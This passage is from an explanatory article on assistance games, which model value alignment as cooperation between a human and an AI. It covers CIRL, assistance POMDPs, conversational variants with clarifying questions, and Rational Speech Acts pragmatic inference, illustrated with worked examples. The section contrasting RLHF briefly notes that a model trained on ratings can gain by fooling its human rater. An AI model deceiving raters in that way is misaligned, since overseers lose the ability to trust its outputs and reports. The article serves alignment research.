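# Assistance games in which the human and the AI communicate in natural language

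## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which one agent helps another whose goal it does not know. The two players are a human and an assistant, which may be a robot or software. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows this, so the assistant has to infer it from the human's behaviour while trying to help. AI researchers use the model to study value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its users actually have. In the earliest versions, the human acted physically, for example by making a staple or steering a robot, but later versions let the human speak.

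The motive for assistance games is that people are bad at writing down their goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The designer of an assistance game specifies only that there is a goal, that the human knows it, and that the assistant's reward depends on it, without specifying the goal itself.

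### The formal definition

Assistance games build on the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent making a series of decisions. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives clues about the state, keeps a probability distribution over the possible states (its belief), and uses that belief to choose actions. Some actions are then worth taking mainly because they reveal information about the state.

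An assistance game adds a second player to the Markov decision process and hides one thing from it. In the form that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it, and that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, restate, the game consists of:

- a set S of world states s, which both players see;
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ of actions for the assistant (the R stands for "robot");
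- a set Θ of possible intents θ;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a shared reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a number that depends on the state, both actions and the intent;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the distribution over first states and intents, which both players know.

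The game begins with an initial state and an intent drawn from the prior. The human sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At each step, both players act, each sees what the other did, and the state changes, while the intent stays the same. The assistant's policy can use the full history of states and actions but not the rewards, which would reveal the intent. An intent can be anything that determines what counts as success. Laidlaw and colleagues mention a coding task in which the intent θ is the set of tests that the finished program must pass.

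Write πᴴ for the human's policy and πᴿ for the assistant's. The joint expected return of the pair is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the draw of the first state and intent and over all the chance in the policies and the world. An optimal policy pair makes J as large as any pair can. Since the average runs over intents, a good pair is one that does well across the range of people the assistant might meet, weighted by how common the prior takes them to be.

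In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version of the assistance game, both players move at once, while in other versions the human goes first. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of the world. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the 2016 formulation, as the simplest base case of a wider family.

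### Actions that earn reward and carry information

Before CIRL, a common way for a machine to learn a goal from a person was inverse reinforcement learning. The machine watches someone act, assumes that they act well, and infers a reward function that would explain their actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in this as a way to build assistants. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from watching someone make their morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. Second, and more seriously, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as though no robot were watching. A person who knows that a robot is learning may do better to slow down, show it where the spare coffee is, or explain the steps.

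Each human action in an assistance game therefore both earns reward directly and changes the assistant's belief about θ, on which the assistant's later actions depend. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a minimal version of the game, in which the human's policy maps a hidden state to an action and the assistant's policy maps that action to one of its own. In each round, the assistant can learn about the hidden state only from the human's action.

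Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the trade-off between the two roles with a two-move game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ lies between 0 and 1, and the assistant initially considers every value equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant then can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

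Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Considering the first move alone, the human does best by making two staples, which are worth 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But if the assistant expects the human to choose the first move with the highest immediate reward, it can conclude from two staples only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples rather than 50 of each. At the true θ, the 90 staples are worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the assistant would have inferred that the human values the two about equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 on the first move to gain 4.1 on the second.

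A human who ignored the assistant would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. In the optimal solution, the human does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. The lower limit is the θ at which two staples followed by 90 more, worth 92(1 − θ), have the same value as one of each followed by 50 of each, worth 51 for any θ. Nothing changes outside this range, so the average value over all intents rises only from 69 to about 69.3. The example shows that the way an expert would act alone may not be best in front of a learner, though how much teaching helps depends on the game.

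The same paper also reports a simulation on a grid, in which a simulated human steered a robot for the first half of an episode and the robot then acted alone. In the paper's example, the expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations that took the robot's learning into account left it with clearly lower regret, meaning the reward it lost by not knowing θ. An algorithm played the human, so the result shows how people would benefit from acting, but not whether they act that way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) later solved larger games and found the same pattern, in which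 the human teaches, the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching, and the human ends up better off.

An assistant that overlooks the informative role of the human's actions can become impossible to steer. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second can take it at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the human is just building, it treats a block at the side as twice as likely from someone who wants the first shape, so seeing one at most doubles the odds of that shape. A robot that initially gave the first shape a probability below one third will still consider the second more likely, and will finish the second shape whatever the human does. If the robot instead assumes that the human places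 blocks knowing the robot will interpret them, a block at the side shows that the human wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a human *pedagogic* and such a robot *pragmatic*. The pedagogic human has to keep track of what the robot already believes, and so needs a policy that depends on the robot's belief as well as on the state and the intent.

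The fault in inverse reinforcement learning is even clearer when people use language. People describe their goals to change what the listener does next, but inverse reinforcement learning models the person as acting alone, so it cannot represent this purpose. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that under inverse reinforcement learning, you can only show the system how you would like it to talk, not describe your goals to it in natural language.

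### Best responses and the assistance POMDP

An optimal pair specifies a policy for both players, but a designer controls only the assistant. In practice, the designer adopts a human model πᴴ, an assumption about what a person with a given intent would do, and looks for an assistant policy πᴿ that maximises J(πᴴ, πᴿ) with πᴴ held fixed. Such a policy is called a best response to πᴴ.

Fixing πᴴ leaves a game with one player. From the assistant's side the human becomes part of the environment, a part that happens to react differently for different θ. The full state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees s. The human's actions serve as clues about θ, and to predict the next state the assistant combines the transition rule with what πᴴ implies the human will do. This is a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, call it the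 *assistance POMDP*. The assistant's belief b changes by Bayes' rule. When the human takes action aᴴ in state s, the new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ),

so each intent gains or loses weight according to how likely a person with that intent was to act in that way.

Everything the assistant learns about the intent depends on its model of the human. The two robots differed only in what they assumed about the human, but the block at the side shifted one robot's belief slightly and the other's completely. A model can also overestimate how well people act. In the grid simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to perfect the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at a middle setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, while one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many intents that would have produced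 the same path, and the human has no way to show it which is right.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a special case, since a best response requires it when the human acts as if alone. The office-supplies game shows that this pair of policies is unstable, because once the assistant reasons this way, the human does better by departing from expert behaviour. In an optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other. Emmons and colleagues point out that there may be several such pairs, because the players can settle on different ways of communicating. An assistant built for one convention may misread a person who follows another.

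Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the game into a different POMDP, in which a coordinator sees what both players see and gives each of them a rule for acting. The human's policy is therefore computed rather than given. They used this to prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. Both POMDPs are hard to solve in general.

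### Where the idea came from

Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to two sources. The older is the hidden-goal Markov decision process, described in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). A shorter, earlier conference paper of the same title had presented the idea under the name "assistant POMDP". At the start of an episode, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, and the assistant sees everything except that goal. The person's policy is part of the problem description and need not be optimal in any sense. Assistants built this way substantially reduced users' work in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a folder-navigation task.

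Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, behaving according to a model. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, keeps the hidden goal but makes the human a player who chooses a policy and can therefore have a reason to teach the AI. Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, so neither has to be written into the objective.

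In 2020 Shah and colleagues argued that an assistance game should work better than learning a reward function first and then acting on it. As Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, a reward-learning system can be thought of as two modules, one that estimates what the human wants and one that carries it out. An assistant does both in a single process, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later. For example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. All three pies use the same crust, so an assistant can make the crust, ask Alice when she comes home, and then add the filling. A system that must finish learning before it acts can't plan this way.

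Shah named two more advantages. The first is that an assistant asks only about what affects its coming decisions, whereas a system trying to learn the entire reward function has reason to ask where Alice would like to hide if Martians landed. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) builds on this point with an assistant that advises a person instead of taking over. Because this assistant learns while it helps, it can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its decisions. The second advantage is that an assistant can learn from what people do within a single task, and fetch the mixing bowl when it sees someone gathering ingredients. Assistance loses its advantage over reward learning if the game consists of a phase of pure communication followed by a phase in which the assistant acts alone, because Shah and colleagues showed that such a game is equivalent to reward learning.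 Their argument is also about mathematically optimal agents. It doesn't show how to build one, and an imperfect assistant might plan badly around answers it hasn't heard yet.

### The contrast with learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Laidlaw and colleagues described in 2025 as part of the dominant way of training AI assistants, people compare or rate a model's outputs. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In an assistance game, the human is a player rather than a rater, and the assistant's reward depends on θ, whatever the human thinks of the result. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a model under RLHF can gain by fooling a rater, while an assistant in the game gains nothing from a human who is pleased by mistake. They add that rating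 single replies discourages clarifying questions, whose benefit arrives only some turns later. However, Emmons and colleagues observe that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games, and Shah told TalkRL that training on human feedback could produce a system that behaves as an assistant in the game's sense. The protection against deception also depends on a training reward that follows θ. For chatbots, whose actions would be messages, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model, given a description of the task, should judge whether the conversation got it done, and any error in that judge becomes an error in the reward.

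## Adding messages to the game

The simplest way to let the human in an assistance game speak is to attach a message to each move. Emmons and colleagues do this by making every human action a pair of an ordinary action and a message. The assistant receives the message exactly as the human sent it, and the message has no other effect. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the assistant speak too. In their example, a shopping agent fills a cart for someone who wants to bake a cake. The person's intent is the cart they want, the agent can ask questions in ordinary language, and the person acts by replying. Ma and colleagues then extend the game to goals that change during the conversation.

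### The conversational assistance game

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make the conversation part of the game's state and call the result a *conversational assistance game*. It has the usual components of an assistance game, most of them in a new form.

Each state s is a pair (w, h), where w is the state of the outside world, such as a kitchen or a codebase, and h is the list of messages so far. External actions, such as picking up a pan, change only w, while messages add to h. The players take turns, and the human goes first.

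Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sort messages into six kinds. One of their test queries, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", is a *request*, the message with which the human opens the conversation. It is ambiguous because the 1947 film, the 1973 television film and the 1994 remake cast different actors in the role. The assistant can send a *question*, such as which version the human means, and the human replies with an *answer*. The assistant can instead name an actor straight away, which is a *verbal action*, a message that does what the human asked for. If it names Edmund Gwenn, who played Santa in 1947, a human who meant the remake can send a *correction*. An *ending* message closes the conversation and the game.

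Intents are written in ordinary language. For the film query, the intent might be to learn who played Santa in the 1994 remake. In another set of tests, an assistant in a simulated home gets a request, such as to prepare an omelette for breakfast, and the intent is a list of preferences, such as using non-dairy milk and serving drinks first.

The shared reward has two parts:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = G(s, θ) − C(aᴴ, aᴿ).

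G is the goal reward, which is never negative and is given only when the game ends. C is the cost to the human of reading the assistant's messages, writing their own and dealing with wrong actions. The human sets C, and the assistant knows it. In the question-answering tests, C depends on the human's word budget, meaning how many words per message they are willing to read and to write. A message within the budget adds nothing to C. Beyond the budget, the amount added rises linearly, reaching 1 at twice the budget. If the budget is 50 words, a 75-word reply adds 0.5 to C, which is half of the best possible score for a final answer.

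Because G can take intermediate values, the assistant may do well without learning θ. Given the Santa query, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions at once. An answer like this serves people with different intents, but they have to read more.

Either player can have the power to end the game. Earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts, so the assistant has to ask any questions beforehand. If the human decides when to stop, the human can correct a wrong answer, so the assistant can also learn by acting. REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built on this definition, takes this into account when it chooses between asking and acting.

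As in other assistance games, fixing the human's policy turns the game into an assistance POMDP. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the human always opens with a request and replies to every question. When the human controls when the conversation ends, they respond to each verbal action by either correcting it or ending the conversation. In the tests, a language model plays the human and leaves all physical actions to the assistant.

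### How messages differ from other moves

In the office-supplies game, a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 by making one of each item to show the assistant that they value the two almost equally. If they could tell the assistant this without reducing the payoff, they would make the two staples they prefer, the assistant would still make 50 of each, and the pair would earn 51.02 instead of 51. Because a message need not change the state of the world, the human no longer has to choose a worse action to send a signal.

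Averaged over all intents, however, free messages raise the value of that game by less than 0.01. The assistant has only three options, and it can already learn almost everything it needs to choose between them from the human's three moves. Language helps more when the assistant has many more options than the human has moves. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but the rest are enough to specify one shopping cart or program among an enormous number.

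The meaning of a message depends on convention. An observer can learn something from seeing a person make staples because making staples is useful to people who want them, but the word "staples" is useful only if the listener knows what it means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the optimal pair as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Players with no common language have to develop a code as they play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives two pairs of learning algorithms for such players, but the faster pair works only if both players start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant.

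Codes made out of actions can be very unnatural. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two computers that differ only in who made their main processor. The assistant must later choose between a machine built around graphics processors and one that is not, without knowing which the person prefers. The person could reveal this preference by picking the first computer if they like graphics processors and the second if they don't, regardless of which computer they would rather use. This works only if both players have settled on the code, and Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that a person would play this way. With language, the person can say which machine they prefer. Emmons and colleagues prove that when messages pass freely in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the human makes such choices purely on their immediate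 merits.

Letting both players speak also gives the assistant more control over what it learns. It can choose which part of the human's intent to ask about next, whereas an assistant that can only watch may have to wait for the human to do something revealing.

### Could the human just state the goal?

In a conversational assistance game, intents and messages are both texts, so the human could start by sending the intent θ itself. This might seem to make the game trivial, because the assistant would then have an ordinary planning problem with a known goal.

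*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves a general version of this for teams with a shared reward. As in the conversational game, messages in the model affect what teammates believe without changing the world, and any penalty for communicating is subtracted from the reward. If there is no penalty, a team can do no better than to have every member share everything they observe. Teammates who know everything the team has observed can work out what they would have heard under any other policy, even one where members keep quiet or lie, and act as they would have acted then, so they can always match its result. The argument relies on the shared reward. When interests conflict, messages that carry no penalty are cheap talk, which the listener may have reason to doubt.

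Free communication also makes it easier to compute a good plan. Pynadath and Tambe show that the team's problem then has no higher computational complexity than planning for a single agent that sees only part of the world. But *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) finds that this advantage disappears if each message carries a penalty, because deciding when to communicate is then as hard as the original problem.

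Nguyen-Hien and colleagues exclude the trivial case by assuming in their definition that the human's first move does not fully reveal θ. But in their question-answering tests, the human has no incentive to withhold information. Each ambiguous query comes with an unambiguous version that the human could have asked, which easily fits within the 50 words allowed without penalty. The simulated human starts with the ambiguous version only because the test supplies it.

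Whether the assumption is realistic therefore depends on how people communicate. Pynadath and Tambe's result requires messages to be free, the sender to be able to express everything relevant, and the receiver to understand it correctly. Each of these conditions can fail when a person talks to an assistant.

### Speaking takes effort

Suppose the human has one of eight equally likely intents, and the assistant earns 1 for serving the right one and 0 otherwise. The human can send a message of b bits, each of which answers one yes-or-no question about the intent, at a cost of c per bit. The message narrows the eight intents down to one of 2ᵇ equal groups, and the assistant guesses within that group. It is right with probability 2ᵇ/8, so the message is worth

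2ᵇ/8 − cb.

| Bits sent | Chance of serving the right intent | Value at c = 0.1 | Value at c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Suppose each bit the human sends subtracts c from the payoff. The human should state the intent in full if c is below 7/24, or about 0.29 (for example, 0.1), and say nothing and let the assistant guess if c is higher (for example, 0.3). A partial message is never best, because each extra bit doubles the chance of success and so adds more than the bit before it.

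This last result depends on the assistant getting no credit for a near miss. Suppose instead that the intents form four pairs, such as oat milk and soya milk, and the assistant earns 0.9 for serving the other member of the right pair. At c = 0.1, naming the pair is worth 0.75 and naming the exact intent is still worth 0.7, so the human should name only the pair.

The formula also assumes that the message has the same length for every intent. The players could instead agree that silence stands for one intent, the two one-bit messages for two others, the four two-bit messages for four more, and a three-bit message for the last. The human would then always convey the intent, using 1.625 bits on average, and even at c = 0.3 the game would be worth about 0.51. But this works only if the assistant knows the code, including what silence means. The example also leaves out questions, corrections and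 misunderstandings, any of which could change how much the human should say.

People and models can develop shorter codes through practice. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a model described images over 20 rounds to a person, who clicked on the image they thought it meant. A model trained to maximise success minus the cost of its messages communicated more successfully and efficiently as the rounds went on. Models trained for success alone were more accurate, but they used much longer messages and did not improve over time.

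For many tasks, a full statement of the intent would be impractically long. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers make a map as large as the empire it shows. To specify every detail of an image, someone might need a prompt on the scale of its pixels. A good prompt leaves most details implicit, so the person has to judge which ones the assistant needs.

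Long messages can also cause problems for the assistant. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested language models on 60 requirements across three tasks. Putting all the requirements into a single prompt worsened performance because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but writing them would take just as much work.

### People cannot fully say what they want

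An assistance game assumes that the human knows θ. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that people often start without a settled intent and discover what they want by looking at possible results. They describe someone who asks for a personal essay and finds the draft too neutral, but doesn't know what tone they would like when the assistant asks. One version then seems too emotional and the next too distant. The person realises only after several more turns that they want something revealing but restrained.

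Kim and colleagues model this with a simulated user who can state only the intents they have already discovered. A user who wants a poem about a pet, but has not yet thought of a cat, cannot answer "what type of pet?" but can recognise the idea if the assistant suggests a cat or writes a poem about one. When Kim and colleagues told a Llama model to help such users discover their intents, it mainly asked questions they could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model with the same instructions offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

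Kim and colleagues built the inability to answer into their simulated users, so these results do not show how common that inability is among people. They also had 75 people complete writing tasks. Participants were more satisfied and finished faster with a model trained to help them discover what they wanted than with the comparison models, which suggests that the approach is useful outside the simulation.

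People may leave out important details even when they have a definite target. M R and colleagues ran 456 sessions in which 76 people tried to get an AI assistant to match reference images by writing their own requests and answering its questions. A model trained to ask more useful questions matched the images more closely than the original model, with fewer questions and in less time. How much people conveyed about the target therefore depended partly on what the assistant asked.

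### Words leave the intent open

Someone who knows what they want and is willing to explain it may still use words that fit several intents. *On the origin of ambiguity in efficient communication* (2011) argues that efficient communication unavoidably produces ambiguity when expressions take effort to produce. A speaker can save effort by using the same expression for several meanings, as long as the listener can usually tell which one is meant. The Santa query is short for this reason, and it works well with a listener who happens to be thinking of the same film.

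A clear statement can also cover cases the speaker never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. His words accurately described what he had in mind, but they also applied to his food. An assistant that treated the sentence as a complete description of θ would grant the wish and harm him.

Assistants can often fill the gaps from general knowledge, though not reliably. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that language models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and that this behaviour was more likely to get worse when developers updated the model. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed information from requests to deep research agents, AI systems that look up sources and write reports. Leaving out the user's preferences generally lowered scores only slightly, and often not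 by a statistically significant amount. Scores fell further as requests became vaguer. The agents' citations stayed about as accurate, but their reports covered less of what the user wanted to know. Agents that scored higher on complete requests generally lost more points on the vaguest ones. They had more points to lose, but the losses show that even strong agents could not reliably guess what the user had left out.

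## Working out what a speaker wants from the words they chose

A request that fits several intents can still be evidence for one of them. Suppose someone asks an assistant to find "a hotel" when they could have asked for "a hotel with parking". They might still want parking, but someone who needed it would probably have mentioned it. Linguists call this *pragmatic inference*. The listener works out what a speaker means by asking why they chose these words over others. An assistant that reasons this way can infer some of what people leave unsaid, provided it has a good model of how they choose their words.

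### The Rational Speech Acts model

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners take speakers to be cooperative and reason back from their words to their purpose. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), describe a model that turns this idea into probabilities, called Rational Speech Acts or RSA. It has three imaginary agents. A *literal listener* L₀ knows only what words mean. A speaker S₁ chooses words that would inform the literal listener. A *pragmatic listener* L₁ hears the words and infers which intent would have led such a speaker to choose them. For a message u and an intent θ, the formulas are:

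L₀(θ | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(θ) · P(θ)

S₁(u | θ) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(θ | u) − cost(u)])

L₁(θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | θ) · P(θ)

In the first formula, ⟦u⟧(θ) is 1 if the message is true of the intent and 0 if it is false. The literal listener rules out the intents that don't fit the message and weighs the rest by the prior P(θ). In the speaker's formula, ln L₀(θ | u) measures how informative a message is. It is zero if the message makes the literal listener certain of the right intent, and it falls as the listener becomes more likely to guess wrong. The cost term represents the effort of producing the message, measured for example by its length.

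The number α measures how rational the speaker is. As Degen (2023) explains in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, a speaker with α = 0 picks messages at random, while one with a very large α always picks the best message. At α = 1, if messages take no effort to produce, the speaker chooses each one with probability proportional to the literal listener's chance of inferring the intent correctly from it.

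The pragmatic listener's formula is Bayes' rule. An assistant in an assistance game updates its belief by the same rule, with S₁ as the human's policy πᴴ. RSA can therefore supply the human model for an assistant that interprets what the human says.

In the hotel example, suppose the two intents, a hotel only and a hotel with parking, are equally likely, and ignore cost. "Hotel" is true of both, so the literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "Hotel with parking" is true only of the intent that includes parking. A speaker who doesn't want parking always says "hotel", the only true message available. A speaker who wants parking can truthfully say either, and says just "hotel" with probability 1/(1 + 2^α).

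At α = 1 that probability is 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "hotel" weighs 1 against 1/3 and concludes with probability 3/4 that the speaker doesn't want parking. At α = 4, someone who wanted parking would fail to mention it only one time in 17, so the listener's probability rises to 17/18, or about 0.94. *Colors in Context* (2017) notes that in RSA generally, the more reliably speakers choose the best message for what they mean, the more a listener can infer when they don't choose a particular message.

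The inference is weaker when the extra words take effort to say. If "with parking" has an effort penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, the penalty exactly cancels the information the words add, so a speaker who wants parking leaves them out half the time. A listener who hears only "hotel" then assigns a probability of 2/3 to "no parking wanted", for any α. Prior knowledge can also outweigh the choice of words. If 80% of guests want parking, hearing "hotel" at α = 1 raises the probability of "no parking wanted" only from 0.2 to 0.36, so the assistant should still expect the guest to want parking.

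The reasoning can continue beyond L₁. A speaker who expects a pragmatic listener has more reason to mention parking, and a listener who knows this can conclude more when the speaker doesn't mention it. At α = 1, further rounds raise the probability from 3/4 to 5/6, then to 7/8, and towards 1 in the limit, where "hotel" becomes a code for "hotel without parking". *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) analyses RSA as a recursion of this kind.

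People seem to stop reasoning much earlier. In most of the experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants did no better than chance when the right interpretation required more rounds than L₁ uses, though one study found that about 15% of participants reasoned more deeply. RSA predicts people's interpretations well at the shallower level. In one experiment, participants saw a few geometric shapes and divided $100 in bets among the ones a speaker might mean. The model closely matched their average bets once it included their prior expectations.

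The evidence is better for listeners than for speakers. Goodman and Frank describe a game with three faces: one with glasses and a hat, one with only glasses, and one with neither. "My friend has glasses" should be enough to pick out the face with only glasses, but helpful speakers often add that there is no hat. An assistant that expects people to say no more than they need may therefore read too much into the extra words.

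### Two players who reason about each other

The speaker in RSA wants to be understood, whereas a human in an assistance game wants the task to go well and cares about being understood only to the extent that it helps. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) adapted the reasoning of speakers and listeners to assistance games. They used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human communicates through actions.

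Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief is b, and the players now take actions aᴴ and aᴿ. The human sees the robot's action first and then chooses according to

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

The human's policy has the same form as the RSA speaker, with β in place of α and expected reward in place of informativeness. Q depends on what the robot will do after it updates its belief, so the human has a reason to choose revealing actions. The robot uses the human's policy to update its belief by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected Q.

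The definitions are circular, because the right way to interpret an action depends on Q, and Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game. At each step they look for a fixed point, where the human's way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting are each right given the other. They also assume that the human can tell what the robot believes, perhaps from its behaviour, and treat her errors about the robot's beliefs as part of the noise in her choices.

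The solution was tested in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where a human and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread. Only the human knows the recipe, and she cannot or will not tell the robot. In one case she wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. At her second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she acts as if the robot already knows the recipe fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps her make soup. Her actions are the same with both robots, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret those actions differently. Her not adding spinach is evidence of what she wants, just as a speaker's not mentioning parking is evidence of what the speaker wants.

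With four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each pair would cook the right one:

| Human's rationality | Human ignores the robot's learning, and robot assumes so | Human and robot reason about each other |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Mutual reasoning helped little when the human's choices were close to random. But at β = 5, it did better than the other approach did with a perfectly rational human. These are best-case results because the simulated human's behavior matched the robot's model exactly. Pragmatic inference can be harmful when the model of the human is wrong.

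There may be more than one fixed point, as with optimal pairs of policies. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a person could press a blue button to ask for a red object if both players expect that code. RSA avoids much of this problem by starting from a literal listener who already knows the language.

### Following an instruction and learning a preference

An assistant can follow an instruction by identifying the action the speaker has in mind, but to act well later without another instruction, it has to know why the speaker wanted that action. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is expensive. An assistant that just follows instructions books the flight and learns nothing for next time. One that applies inverse reinforcement learning to the choice might conclude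 that the traveller likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the traveller said "the JetBlue flight", not "the expensive flight", which suggests that they care about the airline and may still prefer to pay less when everything else is equal.

Lin and colleagues model a speaker who chooses words for two purposes. Given a set of options M, the speaker says u with probability

S₁(u | θ, M) = λ · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − λ) · p_reward(u | θ).

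Under p_action, the speaker finds the best option for θ and chooses words that would lead a listener to pick it. Under p_reward, the speaker describes θ itself, regardless of the options. The weight λ represents how nearsighted the speaker is. The assistant inverts this model with Bayes' rule to get a belief about θ, which it carries into the next round.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers for a flight-booking game. One played a user with randomly assigned preferences over eight flight features, such as price and airline, and the other played the assistant. In the first round, both saw three flights, and the user described the best one in their own words. In each of the next five rounds, they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess which one the user would prefer or ask for another description. Correct guesses earned points and wrong ones lost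 them, so users had a reason to give descriptions that would also help in later rounds. The workers played 813 games and wrote 2,568 messages.

The models then took the assistant's place in 91 of these games. After each message, Lin and colleagues measured how often a model's estimate of θ picked the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A model that learned only from the flight the words referred to was right 52.8% of the time. One that used the words only as a description of preferences reached 57.8%, and the full model reached 59.1%. That is close to the 60.2% a model would score given the exact values of three of the eight preferences and no information about the rest.

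Most of the improvement over the first model therefore came from treating the words as a description, and the choice of flight added only 1.3 percentage points. Descriptions helped most at the start of a game, because people tended to mention the features they cared about most. The choices became relatively more useful later, because people often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight gave some information about every feature. The 91 games were the highest-scoring ones, in which people had communicated best, so the models might do worse with more typical users.

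Lin and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for every message, although messages differed widely. Some contained just enough information to pick out one flight, while others listed airlines the user would never fly with. A model that could rely on whichever was the better guide in each round, the choice or the description, would reach 62.9%, a bigger gain than the full model made by combining the two at a fixed weight. An assistant would therefore benefit from inferring how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

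### Instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

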